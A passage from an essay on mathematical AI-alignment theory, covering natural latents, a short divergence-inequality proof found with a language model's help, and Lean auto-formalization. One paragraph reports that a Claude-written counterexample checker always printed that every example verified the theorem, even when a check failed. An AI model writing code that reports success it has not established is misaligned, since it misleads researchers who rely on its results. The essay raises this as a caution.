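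The later group has produced more specific mathematical work. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on a published theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe. A newcomer can take on this kind of problem because someone else has already stated the theorem.

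### What AI tools change

Altair also tried to hire people to write Lean proofs of two older theorems. Many contractors were interested, but he soon concluded that the job would cost far more than it was worth. About a year and a half later, Lorell proved the natural-latents conjecture in Lean with the help of language models. Theorists may now have less need for a mathematical colleague.

A smaller example from October 2025 shows more clearly what the models contributed. After Harwood and Gillen refuted the resampling theorem, Wentworth and Lorell looked for something that could replace it. Let P be the original distribution over the two observations and the latent variable. Let Q be the distribution after someone redraws the latent using only X₁, and S the distribution after redrawing it using only X₂. If someone redraws it both ways, one after the other, the result is R. An evening's exchange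 with a language model led to a proof that

D(P ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + D(P ‖ S).

In words, the error from redrawing both ways is at most the sum of the errors from doing each separately. The proof is short.

1. The error D(P ‖ R) splits exactly into D(P ‖ S) + D(S ‖ R).
2. One gets S from P, and R from Q, by the same averaging over X₁. Averaging can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so D(S ‖ R) is at most D(P ‖ Q).
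3. Putting this into the first line gives the result.

The refuted theorem needed a limit on D(Q ‖ R), which weights outcomes by their probabilities after the first redraw. The new theorem, which is true, limits the similar-looking D(P ‖ R), which uses the original probabilities. The model helped prove it, but Wentworth and Lorell still had to decide whether it was the result their theory needed. They hoped it would be an important step, and one of them called the episode a small point in favor of using such models in his work.

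AI tools can also create false confidence. When Lorell published his replacement theorem using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a reader had a Claude model write a program to look for counterexamples. It found none, but the reader admitted that they had not read the code. The first version always prints that all its examples verify the theorem, even if a check fails. The later version replaces any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰ when it calculates the errors. One of the counterexamples to the earlier theorem used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, so a search like this could easily have missed it. Lorell's theorem did not depend on the program because he had a written proof, but a researcher working alone might be tempted to rely on one like it.

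A proof in Lean removes much of that risk. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, surveys AI systems from 2024 to 2026 that write proofs for a computer to check, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Its main example is a complete research paper on building every elementary function, such as sines and logarithms, from a single operation with two inputs. The finished Lean version contains no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

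The lecture distinguishes translating a statement from ordinary language into formal language from proving the formal statement, two tasks that people often confuse. A computer can check the proof completely, but it can't guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For an alignment theory, Lean also can't check whether the intended statement is useful for understanding AI systems. For example, Turner's power-seeking theorems would pass every check in Lean, but they are about optimal policies.

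Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help some of the five frameworks more than others. Kosoy can ask for a better bound, as she and Pathak did with GPT-6 Astra, because she has already defined regret. Nobody can ask for a proof that networks contain shards until someone defines a shard. A researcher might get possible definitions from a model, but would still need a reason, and probably an experiment, to choose one.

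Even a precise definition can leave a lot undecided. Adragna, a Dovetail fellow studying whether language models learn natural abstractions, points out that a set of data may contain an enormous number of natural latents. "Dog" could be one for a collection of dogs, but the dogs in any smaller group also share information, and 20 dogs can form more than a million groups. A computer could check whether each group's latent satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, but a researcher would still have to explain why people have a word for "dog" and not for the other groups.
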